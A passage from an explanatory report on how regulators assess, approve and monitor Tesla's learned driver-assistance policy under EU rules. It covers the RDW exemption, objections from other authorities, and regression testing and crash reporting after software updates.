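To be 95% sure of the whole, the assessor needs to be 98.75% sure of each part. The driver test then requires 42 successful drivers instead of 29.

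The table also has no row for a car that fails to brake for a queue, or for an unwanted lane change. Four well-supported rows can look complete, so the assessor has to search for missing claims as well as weak ones.

### The audit

The audit in Regulation 171 covers much of the same material. The manufacturer gives the authority documents that describe what the system does, where its boundaries lie and how its parts connect. The documents also set out the safety concept, meaning the measures that keep the car safe whether or not something breaks. The manufacturer must support the safety concept with an analysis of hazards and the system's response to each. The authority checks this analysis and tests some of the responses in the car. The manufacturer may keep its most sensitive material on its own premises, provided the auditors can inspect it there.

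An auditor cannot read everything, but can trace one hazard from start to finish through the records. For example, the auditor might find "the system steers towards old paint at roadworks" in the hazard list, then look for the requirement it led to, the limiter that meets the requirement, the test of the limiter and the software version tested. If the manufacturer has retrained the lane detection since that test, the result is for a different system.

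The audit also covers the safety management system, the company's arrangements for finding and fixing safety problems from the first design until the cars are on the road. An auditor might ask who has the power to stop a release, or what engineers do when retraining fixes one failure but causes another.

Evidence about the maker's process is easy to confuse with evidence about the product. A record showing that engineers investigated every slow override within a week is evidence about the company, while a robot test in which the car yields after 160 milliseconds is evidence about the car. A careful company can still release a policy that swerves at cones. But nobody can list a learned policy's failures in advance, so the authority also needs to know that the company will notice new ones.

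### What the standards add

Four standards help with different parts of this work.

| Standard | What it deals with | Example at the roadworks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | The torque sensor sticks at zero while the driver steers away from the cones |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise without a fault, and foreseeable misuse | The policy takes old paint for a lane line although every part is working |
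| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components, including their data and training | The training data contains hardly any cones at night |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for vehicles that drive without human supervision | The safety case says nothing about roadworks |

ISO 26262 bases the required engineering rigor on how severe a hazard is, how often drivers are exposed to it and how controllable it is. For the most severe and most frequent hazards, an uncontrollable failure requires the highest of four levels, D. The level drops to C if at least 90% of drivers can avoid harm, and to B if at least 99% can. Overestimating drivers' ability to avoid harm therefore relaxes the engineering requirements for the parts that are supposed to protect them.

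ISO 21448 is the closest fit for a learned policy that makes mistakes without malfunctioning. It classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or harmless, and developers who follow it try to shrink both hazardous groups. It does not show how large the unknown group is. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, is a publicly available specification, which is less settled than a full standard.

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles without a supervising driver, so it does not fit a Level 2 car exactly. It sets no maximum crash rate, but its long lists of topics are useful for finding topics missing from a safety case.

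### The exemption route

On 10 April 2026 the Dutch authority RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised, now called Tesla Assisted Driving. The approved software version was 2026.3.6, according to The Next Web (2026). The system could not receive ordinary approval under Regulation 171 because it does several things the regulation prohibits.

Article 39 of Regulation (EU) 2018/858 allows an exemption for new technology that conflicts with existing rules. The applicant must show that the technology is at least as safe as current rules require, according to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026). A national authority can then grant a provisional approval for its own territory, and other member states may recognise it while they wait for an EU decision. Ford used this route for hands-free motorway driving, according to RDW.

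Tesla's argument that a neural network is incompatible with "traditional rules-based, deterministic regulations" is only partly convincing. Regulation 171 does not require hand-written rules, and most of what Tesla asked for concerns how the car behaves, regardless of its software. But Traficom reports that some exemptions were necessary because the rules do not fully apply to a system that works as a single unit.

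Tesla made five requests for exemption from the 01 series. The table combines the two that differ only in the type of road.

| What Tesla wanted the car to do | Property most affected | Tesla's main evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start manoeuvres itself, without hands-on requests, on highways and on other roads | Controllability | 42 minor collisions in 377 million lane changes, against 1,686 in 500 million by hand | Whether a hands-free driver can correct a bad lane change |
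| Start manoeuvres even when the driver seems distracted or has just had a warning | Engagement | A warning came shortly before only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes | Distraction that triggered no warning |
| Exceed the limits on sideways acceleration | Controllability | 55 to 75% fewer events of 3 m/s² or more than with manual driving | Whether the driver expects them |
| Exceed the detected speed limit to match traffic | Controllability | No faster than the median nearby vehicle in 98% of 680 cases | Empty roads, since every case included another vehicle |

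None of the requests concerns the override clause, so the car should still have to let the driver override its steering with a 50 N push on the wheel.

The request about distracted drivers deserves attention despite the low figure of 2.5%, which amounts to about 13 million lane changes in two months, each within seven seconds of a warning to the driver. Drivers in the other 97.5% were not all attentive either, because a driver can look away for several seconds before any warning appears. Tesla also used the North American driver monitor for this count.

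Its European evidence comes from cameras in engineering cars. In more than 90% of 16,013 lane changes with the system on, the driver made at least one relevant check in the five seconds before the car crossed the line. For lane changes to the right, drivers checked 92% of the time with the system on and 81% of the time when driving manually. This is some evidence that supervising the system doesn't make people stop looking. But the drivers worked for the test programme, and a look at the car's screen counted as a check.

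Comparing how often the system and human drivers reach high sideways acceleration doesn't show whether a supervising driver can control the car. Off the highway in Europe, the system reached 3 m/s² about once every 5 km, while customers driving by hand did so about once every 1.5 km. When the system turns that hard, the supervising driver has to work out whether the turn is an error, which someone who chose to take a roundabout briskly doesn't have to do.

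### What RDW did and what it has published

RDW tested the system for more than 18 months. In June, after a debate in the Dutch parliament, it explained the approval in more detail. Its staff used their own equipment for more than 3,000 hours, on test tracks and public roads, in busy cities and in extreme weather. They checked whether Tesla's data was complete and accurate, and RDW's data experts reviewed the statistics. RDW says it did not base its assessment only on what the manufacturer supplied.

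This is a serious programme, and RDW did not simply accept Tesla's word. However, the hours and test runs show only how much work RDW did. Without a breakdown, an outsider cannot tell how many of the 1,000 test runs involved an override, how large the steering errors were or whether any ordinary customers took part.

| Public | Confidential or unpublished |
|---|---|
| RDW's totals and a description of its method | Individual test results |
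| Tesla's exemption requests and statistical tables | Tesla's full report on driver monitoring |
| Results from Tesla's trained drivers | A comparison with drives by people who were not trained safety drivers |
| The instructions in the owner's manual | Commercially sensitive parts of the application |

RDW says that manufacturers share sensitive information with it and that the law limits what it can release. That is a fair reason to withhold source code or camera designs, but a weaker one for withholding the number of people in a reaction test. When Reuters asked in April, RDW's general manager replied, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively", according to ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026).

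Even the published tables show why independent checking matters. According to Tesla's summary, automatic emergency braking in Europe was 77 to 97% less frequent with the system on, on every type of road except the smallest. But Tesla's table gives 119 activations per million miles on urban collector roads with the system on and 454 without, a reduction of about 74%, which is below that range. On the smallest roads there was no reduction, with 683 activations per million miles with the system on and 654 without. Tesla notes that this result is based on only 37 events and several software versions.

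### Safe compared with what

In April, RDW called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, but in June it called the system "at least as safe", which is closer to the legal test. Both times RDW gave the continuous and strict monitoring of the driver as the reason, so its case depends heavily on driver engagement.

The published comparison does not quite match that conclusion. RDW compared test cars using the system with recent Teslas that did not have it. The test under Article 39 is equivalence to the current requirements, so the natural comparison is with a system that complies with Regulation 171. The choice matters because a car using the system can be safer than one driven manually and still be harder to control than one with a compliant assistance system.

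A direct test would give one group of ordinary drivers a system that follows Regulation 171 and another group Tesla's hands-free version, then surprise both with the same steering errors. If 10% of drivers in each group would leave the lane, the test needs about 111 drivers per group to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that Tesla's version raises that share by less than 10 percentage points. For a margin of 5 points, it needs about 445 per group.

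The choice of comparison also changes the crash figures. In North America, Tesla recorded 0.118 major collisions per million highway miles with the system on and 0.213 in manual driving with active safety features. European customers driving manually on highways had a rate of 0.117, so compared with them the system shows no advantage. This comparison puts the system at a disadvantage, because manual driving in Teslas is safer in Europe than in North America. Neither comparison includes European customers using the European software.

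In June, Reuters raised the more basic complaint that Tesla had shown Swedish and Dutch regulators safety figures that researchers considered misleading (Stan, 2026, *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*). According to a Chinese summary, 新浪科技's *特斯拉被指提交夸大FSD安全数据，误导欧洲监管机构* (2026), Tesla claimed on one slide that its cars using the system travelled more than seven times as far between collisions as the average American driver. Critics replied that Tesla had counted only crashes that set off its airbags, while the figure for other cars included many minor crashes. The average American car is also about 12 years old and lacks much of a new Tesla's safety equipment.

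These are good objections to the slide. Tesla did not respond when Reuters asked about the regulators' emails in May, but its Article 39 evidence partly addresses the objections. In that evidence, Tesla compares Teslas with other Teslas, applies the same definition of a major collision to both groups, and separates cars with active safety features from those without. But the comparison does not control for weather, so if owners switch the system off in heavy rain, those dangerous kilometres are counted as manual driving. RDW says it used the newest Teslas for comparison, which would avoid the problem of old cars.

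The dispute over the slide involves authority, controllability and engagement, because a crash rate combines all three. Randomly assigning drivers to use the system or drive by hand on comparable trips would do much more to resolve it than another set of fleet averages.

### The objections of other authorities

Some Nordic regulators responded favorably. In emails that Reuters obtained, a Danish official said the cars performed "very well" in Copenhagen's rush hour. Traficom views the system positively overall and says it often makes safer decisions than a human driver.

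Traficom's main worry is whether a person can take back the steering in time. A hands-free driver must first reach for the wheel while watching the traffic, and the system may be turning the wheel at that moment. Some Teslas have an unusually shaped steering wheel that may be harder to grip. Tesla's manual warns that the car may make sudden mistakes, and Traficom reasonably concludes that the driver may have to anticipate them.

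In BMW's test in Phoenix, attentive hands-free drivers reacted quickly to an unexpected drift, which partly addresses this concern. But no driver in the test had to counter a sharp turn of the steering wheel at a junction or on ice.

ETSC is more concerned about drivers' attention over months of use. Its letter to the European Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), lists nine questions for RDW, including how the system detects a driver who is holding a phone. The letter also cites two US investigations, into missed red lights and into cameras that lose vision without a proper warning. RDW's reply that American and European software differ is fair, but it does not address ETSC's (2026) reports that drivers in the Netherlands filmed the system crossing solid lines and that a Danish motoring association found a serious error in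 its own assessment.

| Objection | Property | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's hands start off the wheel | Controllability | Surprise errors with ordinary hands-free drivers, including in turns and with each shape of wheel |
| Icy roads | Controllability | The same test on an ice track |
| Speeding | Controllability | The same test at the highest speed the settings allow |
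| Overtaking on two-way roads with bends and hills | Controllability | Trials in which the driver abandons an overtaking manoeuvre halfway |
| Missed red lights and crossed solid lines | Controllability | How early a supervising driver can recognise each error, and whether enough time remains |
| Cameras that lose vision without a warning | Controllability | The delay between loss of vision and warning, measured in low sun and with dirty lenses |
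| Cars that age without regular maintenance inspections | Authority | Steering-robot tests on cars with high mileage |
| Drivers using phones | Engagement | Miss rates for drivers holding phones, reported for each person |
| A name that suggests the car drives itself | Engagement | A survey of what new owners believe under the old and new names |
| Overreliance after months of use | Engagement | Independent filming over several months, followed by a surprise hazard |

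The published dispute is about whether the driver will be ready to pull on the wheel and will have enough time to do it. Nobody in it suggests that a firm pull fails to override the system. Only the point about ageing cars concerns the driver's authority over the car, and Traficom raised it about wear in general.

The German transport ministry came out in favour in October. According to Nedelea, in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*, the ministry had agreed with Tesla on technical and liability questions, and it noted that the system rarely needs the driver to intervene in cities. That is a good argument for the learned policy, but it also adds to ETSC's concern about overreliance, since a driver who hardly ever has to intervene gets little practice.

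### The cut in speed and the vote

Speeding led to the most concrete change. The approved version let the driver set a speed up to 50% above the detected limit. Tesla said the car needed some leeway in case it misread a limit or the surrounding traffic was faster. Traficom replied that the setting also let drivers speed deliberately. A Swedish investigator was "quite surprised" that the system could speed at all.

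*Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that in November RDW approved Tesla's request to reduce the margin by which the set speed can exceed the detected limit from 50% to 10%. The German ministry accepts a 10% margin because small excesses can sometimes help traffic flow. On an 80 km/h road, the change lowers the highest setting from 120 to 88 km/h. For a driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s², the stopping distance falls from about 119 metres to 74. The margin still depends on the limit the car detects, so if the car reads 80 where the limit is 50, a 10% setting permits 88 km/h.

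According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, Tesla also changed the system so that the speed margin returns to zero each time the car starts, attention warnings come earlier, and the driver must hold the wheel above 130 km/h. RDW's notice lists the new name among the approved changes, and Tesla must use it on the car's display and in the manual. These changes respond to the objections about speed, attention and the name, but they do not include a test of ordinary drivers on ice or in the middle of a turn.

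By early December, twelve EU countries had recognised the Dutch approval, most recently Italy, but the committee of member states that decides for the whole EU had not yet voted. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the committee's meeting moved to 15 December, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) describes a vote on that date as possible. According to a Commission letter cited by Jakobi, everyone involved still considered technical changes necessary before EU approval. The Netherlands had submitted a revised list of changes on 10 November.

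Approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France had been among the most vocal critics, but its transport minister said on 4 December that it would vote in favour (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). France also asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system on French roads. If the proposal fails, the national approvals lapse after six months.

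If the vote passes, Article 40 will oblige the Commission to adapt the ordinary rules to the new technology, which Traficom expects to take about two years. Manufacturers other than Tesla will then be able to use the adapted rules. ETSC therefore regards the vote as a major policy decision taken behind closed doors. It wants public discussion first, and supports a British and Japanese call to pause the UN's work on driver assistance rules. Its point about the procedure is sound even if RDW's assessment is right, because other manufacturers will bring different driving policies and driver monitors, which RDW's tests don't cover.

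## Checking the system after approval and after each update

RDW approved version 2026.3.6 of Tesla's software, and RDW's evidence concerns that version. A manufacturer can send a new version to every customer's car overnight. If the manufacturer has retrained the policy, the car may drive differently on any road, including roads unrelated to the reason for the update.

### Why a small update can change a lot of driving

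Retraining a policy on scenes with traffic cones adjusts weights that it also uses for bends, motorcycles and traffic lights, and the policy's last step can turn a small adjustment into a different manoeuvre. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studied a policy in production cars in three Chinese cities. That policy proposes 32 paths for the next six seconds, scores each and follows the best. If "stay behind the van" scores 0.51 and "pull out" scores 0.49, the car stays behind the van, but if retraining lowers the first score by 0.02 and raises the second by 0.02, it pulls out.

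Ren and colleagues retrained only the parts of the network that propose and choose paths. In one experiment, they kept the same recordings and changed only the number of random variations on each path, from three to five. The policy succeeded in 467 of 594 simulated scenes, down from 484. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of the drop, but nobody could have predicted the drop from the size of the change.

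### What an update means for the approval

Regulation 171 requires an identifier, the R171SWIN, for the software relevant to the approval. The manufacturer either stores it in the car or declares which software versions belong to which approval. An inspector can use this information to match a car to its approval, but not to determine how that software version drives.

UNECE also requires a new version number when a change alters a unit's function "as far as this Regulation is concerned". The manufacturer can only find out whether retrained weights do this by testing them, so it should give every set of weights its own version number.

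Manufacturers must also meet Regulation 156, which covers software updates in general. It requires a certified management system for recording versions, protecting updates from tampering and assessing whether an update affects an approved system. Like the audit of the safety management system, this certification provides evidence about the company, not about how the new version drives.

The manufacturer must notify the approval authority of every modification to the vehicle type. The authority then has three main choices:

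- extend the approval, if the change does not adversely affect the conditions for granting it
- require more tests or checks before extending it
- require a new approval, after consulting the manufacturer

A manufacturer probably has to notify the authority when it retrains the policy, even if the network's design stays the same. UNECE defines a vehicle type by essential aspects such as the system's "characteristics and design", and the weights determine most of the characteristics. A manufacturer might still argue that an unchanged design needs no notification, so the authority would do well to settle the point in writing when it grants the approval. More tests are the sensible default for a retrained policy. Extending the approval without tests is appropriate for a corrected menu translation, and a new approval for a car that gains new manoeuvres or sensors.

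Routine inspections are too infrequent to replace notification of updates. Authorities normally check a manufacturer's production controls every two years, and a company that retrained monthly would release 24 versions in that time.

### Running the regression tests

A regression is something that worked in the old version and fails in the new one. Companies may count regressions differently. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA notes that Tesla often uses the term as a metric in internal documents, and asks the company how it defines the term and whether the definition has changed.

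The tester starts by deciding which of the old evidence still applies.

| Evidence for the old version | Does it hold after retraining? |
|---|---|
| Robot tests of the steering override | Yes, if the override is outside the network and its software is identical |
| Proof about the steering limiter | Yes, if the limiter is identical, but a retrained lane estimate needs new tests |
| Bounds calculated from the network's weights | No, new weights need a new calculation |
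| Tests with surprised drivers | Yes, if the largest possible error, the warnings and the feel of the steering are the same |
| Trials of the driver monitor | Yes, if its own network and thresholds are the same |
| Scenario runs and test distance | No, except as support for a prior belief |

The 360 robot runs described earlier take only 12 hours, so the tester should repeat them after each update, even if the override software hasn't changed. The tester also needs to repeat the 45 releases from awkward positions, because what the car does after the driver lets go of the wheel depends on the new weights.

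Tests with ordinary drivers cost more, so a manufacturer will want to reuse the results after an update. Changes to warnings are easy to overlook when deciding whether the old results still apply, but they could make drivers react later even if the policy stays the same. According to NHTSA, Tesla changed its alert for degraded vision from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime. The agency wants to see any studies of how this affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene.

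Next, the tester runs both versions of the policy on the same logged scenes and ranks the scenes by how far apart the two planned paths are. In most scenes, the paths will differ by centimetres. The tester examines the largest differences first, then runs both versions through those scenes several times in a closed-loop simulator.

Testers should also compare the new version with the last fully tested version, not just the one before it. If each of ten updates raises the failure rate in some situation by one percentage point, no single update looks alarming, but the total increase is ten points.

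Releasing the update to a few cars first limits the harm from a bad version but provides little evidence about rare events. At the pace RDW reported for Dutch cars in June, 1% of them would drive roughly 50,000 km in two weeks. Having no incidents over that distance would rule out only incident rates above about one per 17,000 km.

### When the total improves and one class gets worse

Ren and colleagues provide a real example. They retrained their policy to imitate what drivers did in recorded takeovers, then tested it in 587 simulated scenes. Converted from percentages to counts, the failures were:

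| Type of scene | Scenes | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 32 | 37 |
| Meeting an oncoming vehicle | 57 | 22 | 12 |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 29 | 30 |
| Junction | 189 | 61 | 49 |
| Left turn across traffic | 47 | 27 | 17 |
| All | 587 | 171 | 145 |

Failures fell by 15% overall, but rose in two of the five classes. Whether the car became safer depends partly on which errors drivers can correct. Suppose drivers fail to correct one error in five when a vehicle cuts in, because they have little time, and one in 50 in the other scenes. The expected number of crashes is then

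before: 32/5 + 139/50 = 9.2

after: 37/5 + 108/50 = 9.6

so the retrained policy would crash slightly more often despite making 26 fewer errors.

The counts also don't show how many scenes changed. Five extra failures could mean that the new policy fails in five scenes the old one handled and fixes none, or that it fails in 15 scenes the old one handled and fixes ten others. If both versions were equally good, all five changes would be for the worse only 3% of the time, while at least 15 of 25 would be for the worse 21% of the time. The first result is therefore better evidence of a regression. Engineers should examine every new failure in either case.

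The tester should define the classes and set a limit for each before running any tests. Small classes need more scenes. If retraining caused new failures in 3% of the situations where a car passes an obstacle, there is a 22% chance that none of them would appear in 49 scenes. Getting that chance below 5% takes 99 scenes.

### What manufacturers must report

Under Regulation 171, a "safety-critical occurrence" is a collision in which somebody needs medical attention or a protective device such as an airbag deploys. If the system was on during the collision or in the five seconds before it, the manufacturer must notify the authority as soon as practical after learning of it. The manufacturer must then investigate whether the system's operation was related to the crash. If the system was probably a cause, the manufacturer must also describe any design changes it intends to make.

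When a remedy is necessary, the authority informs its counterparts in other countries. GlobalAutoRegs records that countries voted 41 to 0 for guidance on exchanging this information through a shared database called DETA.

The five-second window is too short to include a crash that happens six seconds after the driver switches the system off in a bad position. In its investigation of Tesla's system in poor visibility, NHTSA counts a crash if the system was engaged at any time in the preceding 15 seconds.

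Manufacturers must also report at least once a year. The original text requires these figures:

- known safety-critical occurrences
- the number of cars with the system, and the distance they covered with it active and passive
- the number of times the car responded to an unavailable driver
- the number of times the system switched itself off, divided into failures, system boundaries and other causes
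- the share of the distance driven with the driver's set speed above the limit the system had determined

The list does not include ordinary driver overrides, minor collisions or the earlier warnings to inattentive drivers. If a policy swerved towards traffic cones once every 1,000 km and drivers always steered back in time, the manufacturer could submit every required figure without mentioning the swerves.

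The authority and the manufacturer can agree on additional information to report, so the authority can ask the manufacturer at approval to report overrides. They should also agree on what counts as a "significant" change, including retrained weights, because the manufacturer has to report separately on versions before and after such a change.

Germany and the United Kingdom proposed changes to the reporting requirements in 2024 and again in July 2025 to get better data, and the JRC proposed in December 2025 that manufacturers report manoeuvres the system starts while the driver is disengaged, according to a list of papers from UNECE's drafting group. The 02 series includes specific metrics for yearly reports, and an authority using it should check whether they cover overrides.

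### What a takeover rate measures

Adding overrides to the yearly figures would help, but the total would be hard to interpret. It has three ingredients:

takeovers = policy errors × share that drivers correct + other takeovers

Leave out the other takeovers for a moment and compare three invented versions, with figures per 100,000 km:

| Version | Errors | Share corrected | Takeovers | Errors left uncorrected |
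|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 30 | 90% | 27 | 3 |
| New, with a better policy | 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 |
| New, with less attentive drivers | 30 | 60% | 18 | 12 |

Both new versions reduce takeovers by a third. One of them also quadruples the number of errors that nobody corrects.

The other takeovers can outnumber the corrections. Wang and Zhou excluded 62% of the takeovers they recorded, mostly because they were for planned actions such as stopping at a red light. A version that learned to handle traffic lights would have fewer takeovers even if it was no better at avoiding collisions.

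The number of overrides counted also depends on how an override is defined. Wang and Zhou count each switch from engaged to disengaged. Regulation 171 lets the system stay active while the driver steers, so their method would miss many overrides in a European car. Some overrides are also mistakes. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that a Tesla driver in Texas overrode Autopilot by fully pressing the accelerator, and the car hit a house. A simple count of overrides would not distinguish that driver's action from a successful correction.

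To tell whether the policy is driving better or drivers are paying less attention, the manufacturer needs a way to find policy errors that doesn't depend on the driver reacting. Wang and Zhou's model of human braking can be used for this when a car approaches a slower vehicle. They simulated one second of human driving from the assisted car's starting point and compared it with what the car did. Drivers were more likely to take over when the car closed in more aggressively than the simulated human. A manufacturer can make this comparison for every approach, including those in which the driver did nothing.

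| Measure | If only the policy improves | If only attention falls |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found by analysing all driving, per 1,000 km | Falls | Stays the same |
| Share of those errors that drivers correct | Stays the same | Falls |
| Time or distance left when the driver first acts | Stays the same | Shrinks |
| Long glances away per hour, from an independent camera | Stays the same | Rises |

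These are expectations for a comparable mix of roads and errors. For example, if the remaining errors are more sudden than the old ones, drivers will correct fewer of them even if they watch just as closely. A better policy may also make drivers less attentive, so the manufacturer should publish all four measures for each version and type of road.

### Training on takeovers

Takeover recordings are attractive training data because they contain mistakes made on real roads. But a policy trained simply to imitate the driver learns to brake late if the driver does, and an unnecessary takeover may teach it to avoid a good manoeuvre.

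Ren and colleagues tried to correct for this with 11,162 recordings, each covering the 30 seconds before and after a takeover. They created alternative paths by moving the driver's correction 0.5 to 2.5 seconds earlier and by randomly varying paths the policy had proposed. They then trained a second network to give higher scores to paths close to good human driving and lower scores to what the car had done in the six seconds before a takeover. If an alternative scored clearly higher than the recorded path in those six seconds, it replaced that path as the training target.

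The share of successful scenes rose from 70.9% to 81.6%, compared with 75.3% for simple imitation. This time no class got worse, and failures when another vehicle cut in fell from 32 to 18. But all 587 scenes were difficult ones from takeover recordings, so the experiment doesn't show whether the policy still drives as well in the ordinary traffic that makes up most journeys. The other vehicles also followed their recorded paths and did not react to the car.

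Ren and colleagues tested on recordings they had kept out of training, which guards against tuning to known tests. But separating recordings by event may not be enough if the cars pass the same places every day. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) describes several red-light incidents at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland. The agency understands that Tesla has since addressed the problem there. If cars now stop at that intersection, that is evidence only about that intersection. To find out whether the policy has improved at traffic lights generally, a tester needs similar intersections in places not used in the update.

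Keeping the test recordings separate still leaves out the errors that drivers didn't notice. Suppose that in every million kilometres a policy makes 90 obvious errors, of which drivers correct 99%, and 10 subtle ones, of which they correct half. Retraining on takeovers then removes 80% of the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones:

| Per million km | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 94.1 | 22.8 |
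| Errors left uncorrected | 5.9 | 5.2 |

Suppose that takeovers fall by 76% but uncorrected errors fall by only 12%. This difference is more likely to matter with the method of Ren and colleagues, which trains the policy to avoid whatever preceded a takeover. The takeover rate then partly measures how well the training met its target.

A manufacturer can use the takeover recordings for both training and testing if it sets some aside before training and ensures that no event, driver, or place appears in both sets. It also needs evidence from outside the takeover logs, such as crashes, a random sample of uneventful driving, and errors that the braking comparison found but drivers did not correct.

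### Crash reports, investigations and recalls in the United States

NHTSA requires manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance, and collects complaints from owners. If the reports or complaints suggest a defect, the agency opens a preliminary evaluation, which it may upgrade to an engineering analysis. A recall can follow. For a learned policy, the remedy would probably be another update, which would need the same regression tests as any other.

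The public sees only part of the crash data. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in which Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was engaged, but details were redacted. In November, Hill and Parkinson found the same problem with federal records (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). Knowing that a system was engaged does not establish whether it made a mistake, or whether the driver tried to override it or had time to.

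Investigators can demand that information. Two federal investigations concern the American version of the system that RDW approved:

| | Poor visibility | Traffic violations |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | October 2024 | October 2025 |
| Stage | Engineering analysis since March 2026 | Preliminary evaluation |
| Reports | Nine crashes, one of them fatal | 80 complaints and reports by December 2025 |
| Suspected defect | The system does not detect that its cameras are impaired, or warns too late | The car runs red lights or enters the wrong lane, with little or no warning |

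ETSC's *Tesla “FSD (Supervised)”* (2026), a letter of 12 June to European ministers, described both investigations as ongoing. In the visibility investigation, Tesla's answers to NHTSA's latest questions were due on 12 August, including whether it will file a recall for each relevant update and, if not, why. That investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

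The visibility case shows how hard it is for outsiders to judge a fix. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla began work on better detection of impaired cameras in June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA also learned that limits in Tesla's data and labelling had prevented crashes from being identified consistently, and it believes some may have gone unreported. A fall in reported crashes after an update could therefore reflect incomplete records.

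In the other investigation, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks Tesla to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened adequately in each crash. Tesla must also supply a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, with the planned path, the warnings, the driver's attention status and every steering, brake and accelerator input. The agency also asked for the software version in each incident and the distance driven with the system engaged, which is needed to calculate a rate from the 80 reports.

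European authorities can request information about a crash, but ETSC points out that Europe has no independent body like NHTSA or the NTSB to examine these systems in service. Until it has one, the approval authority could ask for the same timeline after every safety-critical occurrence, and for a sample of ordinary overrides from each new version.
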